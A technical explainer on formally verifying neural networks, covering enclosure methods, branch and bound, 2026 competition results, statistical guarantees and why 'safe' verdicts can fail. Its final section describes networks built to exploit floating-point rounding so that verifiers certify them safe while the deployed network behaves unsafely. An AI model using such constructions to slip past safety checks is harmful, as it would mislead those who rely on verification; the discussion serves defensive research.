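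In the same experiment, the semidefinite method improved more on plain intervals in the deeper layer, narrowing the ranges of individual neurons by 39% in the fifth hidden layer and 62% in the sixth. When Khalife and colleagues passed these ranges to α-CROWN, its output enclosures shrank by about a third. It can therefore be worthwhile to compute bounds with a slow method before running a fast one, especially if an engineer will check many properties on the same input set.

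### Smooth activations

The sigmoid and tanh functions have no straight pieces, but two lines can enclose them over a given range. Where the curve bends downwards, as tanh does for positive z, the secant (the straight line joining the two ends of the curve) lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where the curve bends upwards, the secant lies above it and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes both kinds of bend, the tool uses two tangents, which must touch the curve at points where neither line crosses it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) identifies changes of curvature and large domains as the main causes of loose enclosures. Halving the range cuts the gap to about a quarter, so the lines fit very well on a short range.

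Khalife and colleagues enclose tanh with curves, using nine inequalities. One is h² ≤ 1, where h is the output of tanh. They fit the other eight to sample points, then prove that each holds over the whole range by writing the difference between its two sides in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. On randomly generated tanh networks, star sets gave output ranges 36% to 104% wider than this method, and zonotopes 10% to 36% wider. Star sets and zonotopes rank in the opposite order on the ACAS Xu networks, which use ReLU, so a ranking from ReLU networks doesn't carry over to smooth ones. The ranges from α-CROWN were between 25% narrower and 27% wider than those from the curved enclosure. On the largest networks, the curved enclosure took 378 seconds and the zonotopes about 0.12.

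### Softmax and attention

Attention layers, the main component of language models, contain two further operations. The first is multiplication of two quantities that both vary with the input. Suppose x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying out the brackets gives

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y

This is a linear lower bound on the product. The other pairs of endpoints give one more lower bound and two upper bounds, and the four bounds together are called the McCormick envelope. They are the tightest linear bounds if x and y vary independently, but in attention they often don't. If x and y are the same number in [−1, 1], the product is a square and can't be negative, yet the envelope allows −1.

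The second operation is softmax, which turns a list of scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

A tool can enclose softmax step by step, bounding the exponentials and the reciprocal with secants and tangents, and the product with the McCormick envelope. Interval bounds on a single softmax weight are simpler to compute. The weight rises with its own score and falls with the others, so it is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and the others are at their lower bounds, and smallest when these are reversed.

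With two scores that each range over [−1, 1], the attention weights p₁ and p₂ both lie between 0.12 and 0.88. A method that keeps only these ranges allows the sum of the weights to be anything from 0.24 to 1.76, although it is always 1. An attention layer uses the weights to average a list of values. If all the values were 1, the output would be exactly 1, but the method would bound it only between 0.24 and 1.76. Keeping the equation p₁ + p₂ = 1 removes this error. Much of the difficulty with attention comes from dependences like this one, which accumulate over the many layers of a language model.

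### Training for tight bounds

All these methods assume the network's weights are fixed. An engineer who can still train the network can also train it for weights that make simple enclosures tight.

Each step of interval bound propagation training computes an interval enclosure of the outputs over a ball around the training example. It then applies the usual training loss to the worst combination of scores in the enclosure, with the lowest score for the right class and the highest scores for the others. Reducing this loss requires both narrow intervals and correct answers. Intervals are very loose on ordinary networks, but Salman and colleagues note that a carefully tuned version of this training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, gave the best verified accuracy of its time.

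The experiments by Salman and colleagues include networks from a related method, which trains on linear bounds instead of intervals. All the rows below concern the same layout of two layers with 100 neurons, and ε is the radius for both training and testing:

| Training | ε | Error on ordinary digits | Exact robust error | Best triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% |
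| Linear bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Linear bounds | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

At ε = 0.1, training on linear bounds brought the triangle bound close to the true value. The exact solver also finished on every image for this network, but often ran out of time on the adversarially trained one. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 0.76 percentage points lower than with adversarial training, and about two points lower than with training that ignored robustness. At ε = 0.3, the bound was almost exact, but the network misclassified 39% of unperturbed digits.

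Later methods try to preserve more accuracy by making the training loss less pessimistic. SABR propagates a smaller box around the worst input that an attack finds within the ball. MTL-IBP mixes the loss from an attack with the loss from interval bounds. Neither loss reliably covers the whole ball, so a tighter verifier has to provide the proof after training.

Some of the triangle relaxation's imprecision may be unavoidable. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that it can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, though joint constraints on several neurons can give exact bounds for this function.

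Restricting a network's structure so that it is mixed-monotone avoids set propagation. A mixed-monotone function has an associated function of two arguments that never decreases as the first increases, never increases as the second increases, and equals the original function when both arguments are the same. Evaluating the associated function at opposite corners of a box of inputs bounds every output on that box, whatever the network's depth. The engineer must accept this restriction before training the network.

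## Splitting the problem until it is decided

When an enclosure extends outside the safe set, a tool can still decide the property by splitting the problem into smaller cases and enclosing the outputs of each case separately. Enclosures are tighter on smaller cases. The network is safe if every case is safe, and unsafe if any case contains a counterexample. The best current tools use this procedure, called branch and bound.

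### Attack, enclose, split

Most tools run some version of this loop:

1. Search the input set for a counterexample, usually by projected gradient descent. This attack moves an input step by step towards a worse output and pulls it back whenever it leaves the input set. If the attack succeeds, answer "unsafe".
2. Enclose the outputs, often by linear bound propagation. If the enclosure lies inside the safe set, this case is finished.
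3. If not, split the case in two and add both halves to a list.
4. Take the next cases from the list and repeat. Answer "safe" when the list is empty and "unknown" when time runs out.

The attack comes first because a counterexample makes any attempt at a proof pointless. A graphics processor can then bound many cases at once.

Konstantin Kaulen developed SuperSimple, which stops after the second step, and entered it in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It found 1,007 counterexamples, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs the whole loop, found 1,182. But SuperSimple proved only 544 problems safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of this gap has other causes, since SuperSimple solved nothing on several benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, where both tools worked, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 safe problems and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Attacks find most of the counterexamples, so splitting matters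 mainly for proofs.

### Halving the input set

The simplest way to split is to cut the input set. On the small network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gave y ≤ 3 for the whole square, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. If both neurons' sums range over [l, u], adding the upper edges of their triangles gives

y ≤ 2λ(x₁ − l), where λ = u/(u − l)

Cutting the range of x₁ in half, and then cutting the undecided half again, gives these bounds:

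| Range of x₁ | Range of z₁ and z₂ | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 3 | split |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | 4/3 | safe |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 8/3 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.8 | safe |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 2.4 | safe |

The three safe pieces cover the square, so y ≤ 2.5 holds everywhere.

The choice of input to cut affects how many pieces the proof needs. Cutting x₂ first gives a bound of 8/3 on both halves, and both need another cut, so the proof takes four pieces instead of three. Tools use rules of thumb to estimate which input will tighten the bounds most.

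With many inputs, no such rule helps enough. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The size of the network matters less than the number of inputs. In one competition benchmark, splitting the input set is still practical for networks with up to 68 million parameters, because they have only five inputs, from which a generator produces the image.

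### Fixing the sign of a neuron

The other way to split is to choose an undecided neuron and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the triangle approximation is no longer necessary for that neuron.

Suppose the tool splits the small network's first neuron. If the neuron is inactive, h₁ = 0 and the second neuron's triangle gives y ≤ 2, so this case is safe. If it is active, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and

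y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

which still reaches 3 at (1, 1). The tool must therefore split the second neuron too. With both neurons active, y = 2x₁, and with only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2. Fixing the signs also took three cases, but it gave the exact maximum of 2, whereas cutting the input set gave 2.4.

Splitting on neurons' signs suits images because halving the range of one pixel barely changes the sum at any neuron, while fixing a sign removes a neuron's whole relaxation error and may tighten later layers too. Many neurons keep the same sign throughout a small ball around an image, so they need no splitting. The number of cases can still double with each neuron the tool splits, and Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers depend heavily on heuristics to keep the tree of cases small. NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from logic solvers. It records any combination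 of signs that leads to a dead end and avoids that combination elsewhere in the tree.

Some tools use both ways of splitting. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the French tool PyRAT splits the inputs for small networks and the neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

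### Putting the signs into the bounds

Fixing a sign also restricts the inputs. If the first neuron is active, x₁ + x₂ can't be negative, so the case covers only half of the square. Linear bound propagation doesn't account for this restriction, because in its last step it sets each input to the worst end of its range. A linear programme could include it, but solving one for each of thousands of cases takes too long.

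β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of α-CROWN, instead adds the restriction to the bound itself, multiplied by a number β that can't be negative. Consider the lower bound on y when both neurons are active. In that case y = 2x₁, and ordinary bound propagation gives y ≥ −2, reached where x₁ = −1. No input there makes both neurons active. Since z₁ and z₂ are never negative in this case,

y ≥ y − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ = (2 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ + (β₂ − β₁)x₂

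for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0. Setting both to 0 gives −2 again, setting both to ½ gives −1, and setting both to 1 gives 0, which is exact.

These numbers are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. In a deep network, the tool adds each term when its backward pass reaches the corresponding neuron, so the pass takes hardly any longer. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the tool can tune the βs and the slopes α together by gradient ascent.

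### Whether the loop must end

Splitting neurons gives a complete method for ReLU networks, because the number of neurons is finite and a linear programme decides any case in which the sign of every neuron's input is fixed.

However, the bounds have to use the signs. Suppose the safe set also required y ≥ −0.5. When both neurons are active, nothing is left to split, and a tool that ignored the sign restrictions would get a lower bound of −2 and have to return "unknown". With the βs, the lower bound is 0, which meets the requirement. Gradient ascent may only approach the best βs, so a tool still needs an exact solver to guarantee an answer when the true minimum is very close to the safety limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses such a solver on smaller networks.

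Cutting the input set has no natural last step. As with the ever tighter bounds for sigmoid networks, the loop may run forever if the true maximum exactly equals the limit. The property y ≤ 2 is true of the small network, but some box always contains the corner (1, 1). If that box has sides a and b, the second neuron's sum ranges over [−a, b], and the upper bound on y is at least

2 + ab/(a + b)

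This exceeds 2 however small the box is. Fixing the signs proves the same property with three cases.

Kaulen and colleagues describe PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks. By this calculation, cutting the inputs can't guarantee completeness by itself, so in borderline cases the tool would have to split neurons or switch to an exact method. Fixing a neuron's sign doesn't turn a curved function such as tanh into a straight line, so tools can instead cut the neuron's range into shorter pieces, which has the same weakness as cutting the inputs.

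### Keeping only inputs that could be unsafe

A bound can also show which parts of the input set need no further work. Linear bound propagation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2 for the small network on the whole square. An output above 2.5 therefore requires x₁ > 0.5, so the tool can discard three quarters of the square. On the remaining quarter, the table above gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof. This takes two enclosures and no splitting, while cutting x₁ took five enclosures.

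Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, built such a refinement into CORA. A zonotope expresses the outputs through the same coefficients that describe the inputs, so the input set and the output enclosure are two projections, or shadows, of one higher-dimensional set. A condition on the outputs therefore restricts the coefficients, and through them the inputs. For the small network, the zonotope is y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2. Since e₁ and e₂ are at most 1, it gives the same condition as before, x₁ > 0.5. Koller and colleagues report that repeating this step significantly reduces the number of cases.

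The Clip-and-Verify method gives α,β-CROWN a similar ability under both kinds of splitting. Kaulen and colleagues report that it more than halved the problem size and running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

The set of all inputs that lead to unsafe outputs is the preimage of the unsafe set. The exact method described earlier computes it piece by piece, while refinement only encloses it. If the enclosure becomes empty, the network is safe, but a nonempty enclosure may still include safe inputs.

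Refinement can also stall. With the limit lowered to 1.5, the first step on the small network keeps only inputs with x₁ > −0.5. The next steps raise this bound to about −0.19, 0.01 and 0.13, but it never passes 1/3. The true counterexamples all have x₁ above 0.5, so the tool still has to split the remaining inputs.

### Checking only the boundary

A tool can skip the interior of the input set X if the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) use the fact that such a map sends the boundary of a set onto the boundary of its image. If all outputs from the boundary of X lie in a convex safe set, such as a box, then so do the outputs from the interior.

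Checking only the boundary fails for networks in general. The function ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), which a small ReLU network can compute, is 0 on the whole boundary of the square but 1 at its centre, so a boundary check would miss the peak.

Liang and colleagues tested a network with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs, cutting each side of the input set into 100 parts. They needed 10,000 small squares to prove a property on the whole set, but only 400 segments to prove it on the boundary. On two other networks, the boundary method reduced the total time by about 72%, from 1,856 to 516 seconds and from 306 to 86 seconds.

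The boundary method saves only one dimension, so it helps most when there are few inputs. A box with n inputs has 2n faces, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the tool has to enclose the outputs of every face even if it cuts none of them. Even on the two-input networks, the boundary method was slower until the tool had cut each side into four parts.

Liang and colleagues test whether a network qualifies by using interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is never zero. This shows that the network is one-to-one near each point. They treat it as proof of a homeomorphism, but the network could still send two distant inputs to the same output. The safety argument still holds because it only requires the network to be an open map, which never sends an interior input to the boundary of the output set. A non-zero determinant guarantees this.

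Open maps are also easier to recognise. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh and leaky ReLU are. On random networks with 50 to 80 inputs, checking only the boundary of the input set narrowed the output ranges computed with zonotopes by 2% to 23% on average.

These conditions exclude most of the networks in the competition. ReLU is flat for negative values, so it isn't strictly increasing, and the ACAS Xu networks widen from five inputs to 50 neurons in the first layer. If a network meets the conditions on only part of the input set, the tool can still skip that part, as long as the part doesn't touch the set's boundary. In one example, this left 9,071 of 40,000 small squares to check. In another, it cut the total time by a quarter, even counting the time spent finding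 the part to skip.

### What current tools can solve

The annual competition gives the best overall picture of what these methods achieve. The regular part of the 2026 edition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and each benchmark's proposers set its time limits, typically between 20 seconds and a few minutes per problem. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored proportionally less, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

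| Tool | Score | Solved | Proved safe | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

An AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines published techniques, including zonotopes, star sets and the slope search of α-CROWN, with what they think may be a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Their group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh, solving 1,378 problems, though it entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. Bak is a verification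 expert and one of the competition's organisers, so the result doesn't show what an agent would build for someone who couldn't judge its work.

Tools have clearly improved on ACAS Xu. Three of them solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, while the original solver took from seconds to days and left some unfinished. α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds for each of the first ten problems on the list.

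α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular problems, but this share depends on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons, and without it the share falls to 91%. The CIFAR-100 benchmark is harder than usual because its proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove safe. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 problems that remained.

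Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 come from five benchmarks that test whether an image classifier is robust in a ball around an image. In these problems, hundreds or thousands of inputs vary at once, and each network has many neurons that may need splitting.

The largest group of failures involves two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. They have two or three layers and under 100,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 problems on these networks and failed on 77. A tool called ACT answered "safe" on all 200, but nothing in the competition confirms its answers on the problems that other tools couldn't solve. The proposers had removed images that were easy to prove safe and images on which an attack could fool the network, so the success rate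 on random images would be higher.

VGG-16 is more than a thousand times larger, with 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 problems safe. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In the problems that change only a single pixel, most neurons' signs may stay fixed. The 18 proofs don't imply that the tool could handle larger changes to whole images.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can switch. For example, if a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU never switches and passes z on unchanged. The network can replace it with

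z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which gives the same value but contains two neurons that both switch at z = 2. With a triangle for each, the relaxed value at z = 2 can be anything up to 2.5. The competition's 120 problems of this kind came from older benchmarks, and the rewritten versions had three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple solved 52.

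Time limits can also make networks harder to compare. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, described in the previous section, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks.

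The highest share of undecided images came from the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255. The experiment doesn't show which of the two is more robust. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one, but if every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%.

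## Networks too large for a complete proof

On large networks, enclosures tend to fail because they become too loose to prove anything or because the computer runs out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that tools such as α,β-CROWN normally keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread these matrices over several processors with two techniques already used to train large models. This makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't help when the bounds are too loose.

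### A language model with 124 million parameters

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model gives a score to each of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The goal is to prove that the highest-scoring token stays the same for every input within a small radius of a given input.

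The method starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives describing how each score responds to a small change in each input. Computing it for all 50,257 scores would take too long, so the method builds a zonotope for only some of them. These scores share coefficients, so changes that affect two scores equally cancel when the method compares them. For the remaining scores, it uses a cruder limit on how fast they can change.

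At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 test samples, but this figure depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but an attack changed the prediction on two certified samples, so those certificates were false. A multiplier of 2 removed these failures, and none appeared in 150 checks on GPT-2 across three radii. But choosing a multiplier because attacks stop succeeding is a form of testing, and a sound enclosure wouldn't need a multiplier.

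*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead encloses a language model's outputs using CORA's zonotopes, a method that is sound but incomplete. Even a certificate for the next token would cover only one step of a reply, which may contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it.

### From samples to an output set

Another option is to give up the requirement that the output set contain every output. Conformal inference is a statistical method that computes a set containing all but a small share of the outputs, and it needs only the ability to run the network. It works as follows:

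1. Choose a probability distribution on the input set X, draw inputs from it and run the network on them.
2. Fit a candidate set to these outputs.
3. Draw new inputs from the same distribution, run the network, and score each output by its distance from the candidate set.
4. Sort these held-out scores, pick one near the top, and enlarge the candidate set by that distance.

Suppose the inputs to the small network from the first section are drawn uniformly from the square, and the first 20 outputs range from 0 to 1.8, so the candidate set is [0, 1.8]. Suppose also that, of 99 held-out outputs, the farthest from this set is 1.95, which is 0.15 above it. Enlarging the set by 0.15 on each side gives [−0.15, 1.95], and every point in this interval satisfies y ≤ 2.5.

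If a new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it exceeds all 99 others with a probability of 1/100. In general, with m held-out scores in increasing order R₁, …, Rₘ,

Pr(R_new ≤ R_ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε, where ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With m = 99 and ε = 0.01, ℓ is 99, the largest score.

This probability is an average over all the held-out samples the engineer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a set that contains a smaller share of outputs. In the example, the exact output distribution shows that [−0.15, 1.95] contains only 98.7% of outputs. The engineer therefore needs two numbers: the coverage, which is the probability that a new output falls in the set, and the confidence, which is the probability of drawing a sample that gives at least that coverage.

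With the largest of 99 scores, coverage falls below 99% only if none of the held-out outputs was among the farthest 1%. This happens with a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, so the confidence in 99% coverage is only 63%. For any rank ℓ, the formula is

confidence = 1 − Σ (m choose k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to m − ℓ

More samples can raise the coverage, the confidence or both:

| Held-out samples | Score used | Coverage above | Confidence |
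|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | largest | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | largest | 99% | 99.996% |
| 8,000 | second largest | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 200,000 | third largest | 99.99% | 99.99995% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the network. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, used the settings in the last row on a network with 60 hidden layers, letting each of its 784 inputs range over [0, 1]. They then ran the network on a million new inputs, and 13 outputs fell outside the set, where 99.99% coverage would allow 100.

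### Networks that label every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. With 12 classes and images of 720 by 960 pixels, it produces 8,294,400 scores. A separate guarantee for each score would be useless, because the small probabilities of failure could add up to more than 1. Conformal inference avoids this by giving the whole output one score:

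R = max over k of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ

Here cₖ is the average of the k-th output over the first batch of samples, and τₖ is roughly its largest deviation from that average. If R is at most R_ℓ, the k-th output lies within τₖR_ℓ of cₖ for every k. These bounds form a box that contains all the outputs at once with the stated probability.

The box is often too large, because one unusual pixel widens the limits for all the others. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) therefore combines sampling with the deterministic methods described earlier. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, in the documentation for the verification tool NNV, describes the steps. The method trains a small ReLU network g to imitate the large network f on X, and computes a star set that contains the outputs of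 g. It then uses conformal inference to put a box around the differences f(x) − g(x), and adds this box to the star set. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so this box is smaller than the original one.

Training even a small network to produce millions of scores is difficult, so the method first finds a few directions along which the sampled outputs vary most. g then predicts only each output's position along them. The conformal box also covers the error from ignoring the other directions.

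The final set gives a range of scores for each class at each pixel. A pixel is "robust" if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If another class always has the highest score, the pixel is "non-robust", and if the ranges overlap, it is "unknown".

In the follow-up paper, Hashemi and colleagues replaced the small network with the convex hull of sampled outputs. They projected each held-out output onto the hull and used conformal inference to bound the distance. They applied this method to the first three networks below and the plain box to the fourth:

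| Images | Parameters | Held-out samples | Coverage | Confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

In some of these experiments, they perturbed the whole image within a ball, and in others they darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, changing each colour channel independently, with a perturbation level of 5/255. They also tried α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic methods on the first three networks, but both ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory.

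They tested how loose the sets were by darkening 41,471 pixels (6%) of one CamVid image and running the network on a million random versions. The set was about 1.9 times as wide as the range of observed outputs. About three outputs in a million fell outside it, while 99.9% coverage would have allowed a thousand.

Each guarantee covers perturbations of one image. For a new image, the engineer has to draw a new held-out sample and repeat the calculation. This takes 18.3 minutes per CamVid image, or about 61 hours for 200 images, so a car couldn't use this method to check each camera image while driving.

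NNV and its Python successor, n2v, both include conformal inference alongside their deterministic methods. In the 2026 competition, a tool could answer "safe" but could not attach a coverage level such as 99.9%. SobolBox, another entrant, spreads sample points evenly over the input set, then uses optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, it answers "safe" if the range it found stays within the limits. This range may be smaller than the true one, so SobolBox's developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Unlike conformal inference, SobolBox gives no figure for how much it may have missed.

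Guessing "safe" gains points on average whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16, even though the competition penalizes mistakes heavily. The risk to the score is even lower in practice, because a tool loses points for a wrong "safe" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Failures that the samples miss

The spike from the first section covers only a millionth of the square, so 1,000 held-out samples will almost certainly miss it, and conformal inference will return nearly the same set as before. That set would still contain more than 99% of outputs, even though the network would be unsafe.

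A larger sample strengthens the guarantee but can still leave out rare inputs. Using the largest score, an engineer needs about 6.9 million samples to establish coverage above 99.9999% with 99.9% confidence. Even then, the inputs that push the output above 2.5 make up less than a millionth of the square, so the guarantee could exclude all of them. Reducing the miss rate to one in a billion at the same confidence would take about 6.9 billion samples for each input set.

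An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random, so one who can set x₁ to 0.500001, where the spike peaks, can cause the failure every time. In high dimensions, an attacker doesn't need a spike. Suppose a network averages 3,072 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its output can be anything from −1 to 1, but if the inputs are independent and uniform, their average almost always lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A conformal set would therefore be about a twentieth as wide as the true reachable set, and an attacker could reach an output of 1 by setting every input to 1.

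The same problem makes the CamVid measurement hard to interpret. The set was 1.9 times as wide as the range of a million random outputs, but a deliberately chosen pattern of dark pixels could move the outputs far outside both.

Accidental changes can also differ from the sampling distribution. Rain, for example, darkens neighbouring pixels together, while the samples darkened each one independently. An engineer can allow for a limited mismatch. If no group of inputs is more than ten times as likely in use as in sampling, a miss rate of 0.1% in sampling means at most 1% in use. But the guarantee does not cover inputs that have no chance of being sampled.

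Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the network's answers, for example by taking the most common class. According to VeriVITAL, smoothing gives a guarantee for the worst input in a ball, so it can cover inputs chosen by an attacker. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer has to deploy that classifier instead of the original network and run the network many times for each decision. Conformal inference gives a guarantee for the original network, but only for inputs drawn from the chosen distribution.

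### Measuring the real network or proving a smaller one safe

Hashemi and colleagues agree that deterministic guarantees are often preferable, but argue that statistical ones can still provide useful assurance where deterministic tools can't finish. Their strongest evidence is that both deterministic tools ran out of memory on the segmentation networks and so gave no guarantee, while a statistical guarantee was still possible.

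Researchers often respond to this difficulty by replacing the network with a smaller or simpler one. For the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, the proposers reduced the number of layers and attention heads. They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using an average and spread computed from the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training and is therefore affine. Another benchmark was based on a database search system that used a tree of networks, in which the first network's output determined which one ran next. Verification tools couldn't easily handle this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

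These substitutes are useful for comparing tools, but a proof about them doesn't apply to the original system unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. The method in the NeurIPS paper bounds this difference statistically. The star set provides a guarantee about the small network g, and conformal inference estimates how much the large network f can differ from g. The bound on the difference is the weak point because it covers only inputs that are likely under the sampling distribution.

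A statistical guarantee is most convincing when the main hazard is random and measurable, such as electronic noise in a camera. For example, if a camera takes ten images a second and the noise in each is independent, a miss rate of 0.1% allows an output outside the computed set every 100 seconds on average. Some of those outputs may still be safe, since the computed set is often smaller than the safe set. But the engineer needs further evidence to assume so, because conformal inference doesn't limit how far outside the computed set an output can be.

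## When a verdict of "safe" can be wrong

A verdict of "safe" can be wrong even when the method is sound, because soundness is a property of the method's mathematics only. The program that carries out the analysis may contain a bug, the deployed network may round its numbers differently than the analysis assumes, or the product may run a different version of the network from the one analysed.

### Rounding

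Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers. The machines that run networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The order of additions therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

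(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Rounding is harmless in the small network from the first section because it changes the output by less than a millionth, and the largest output is 0.5 below the limit of 2.5. Rounding can make a verdict of "safe" wrong when the verifier's computed bound is barely within the limit, or when someone has built the network to magnify the error.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed adversarial images that a complete verifier had ruled out. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's layout or weights can use rounding to make CROWN, an incomplete verifier, give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks if it doesn't account for floating-point arithmetic.

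### Networks that detect where they run

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network computes, on hardware where the order of operations may vary from run to run. They proved that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

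Researchers have built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

A small extension of the example network shows how this can work. Add three neurons that ignore the input and always output 16,777,216, 1 and 16,777,216. A neuron in the next layer adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives a value s. The output becomes

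y = h₁ + h₂ + 3 ReLU(1 − s)

In real arithmetic s is 1, so the extra term is 0 and y still never exceeds 2. On a machine that adds from left to right in 32-bit numbers, s is 0 and the extra term is 3, so every input gives an unsafe output. Tests on the deployed machine would reveal this at once, but tests on a computer that adds in another order would not. An attacker could also make the term nonzero only for rare inputs.

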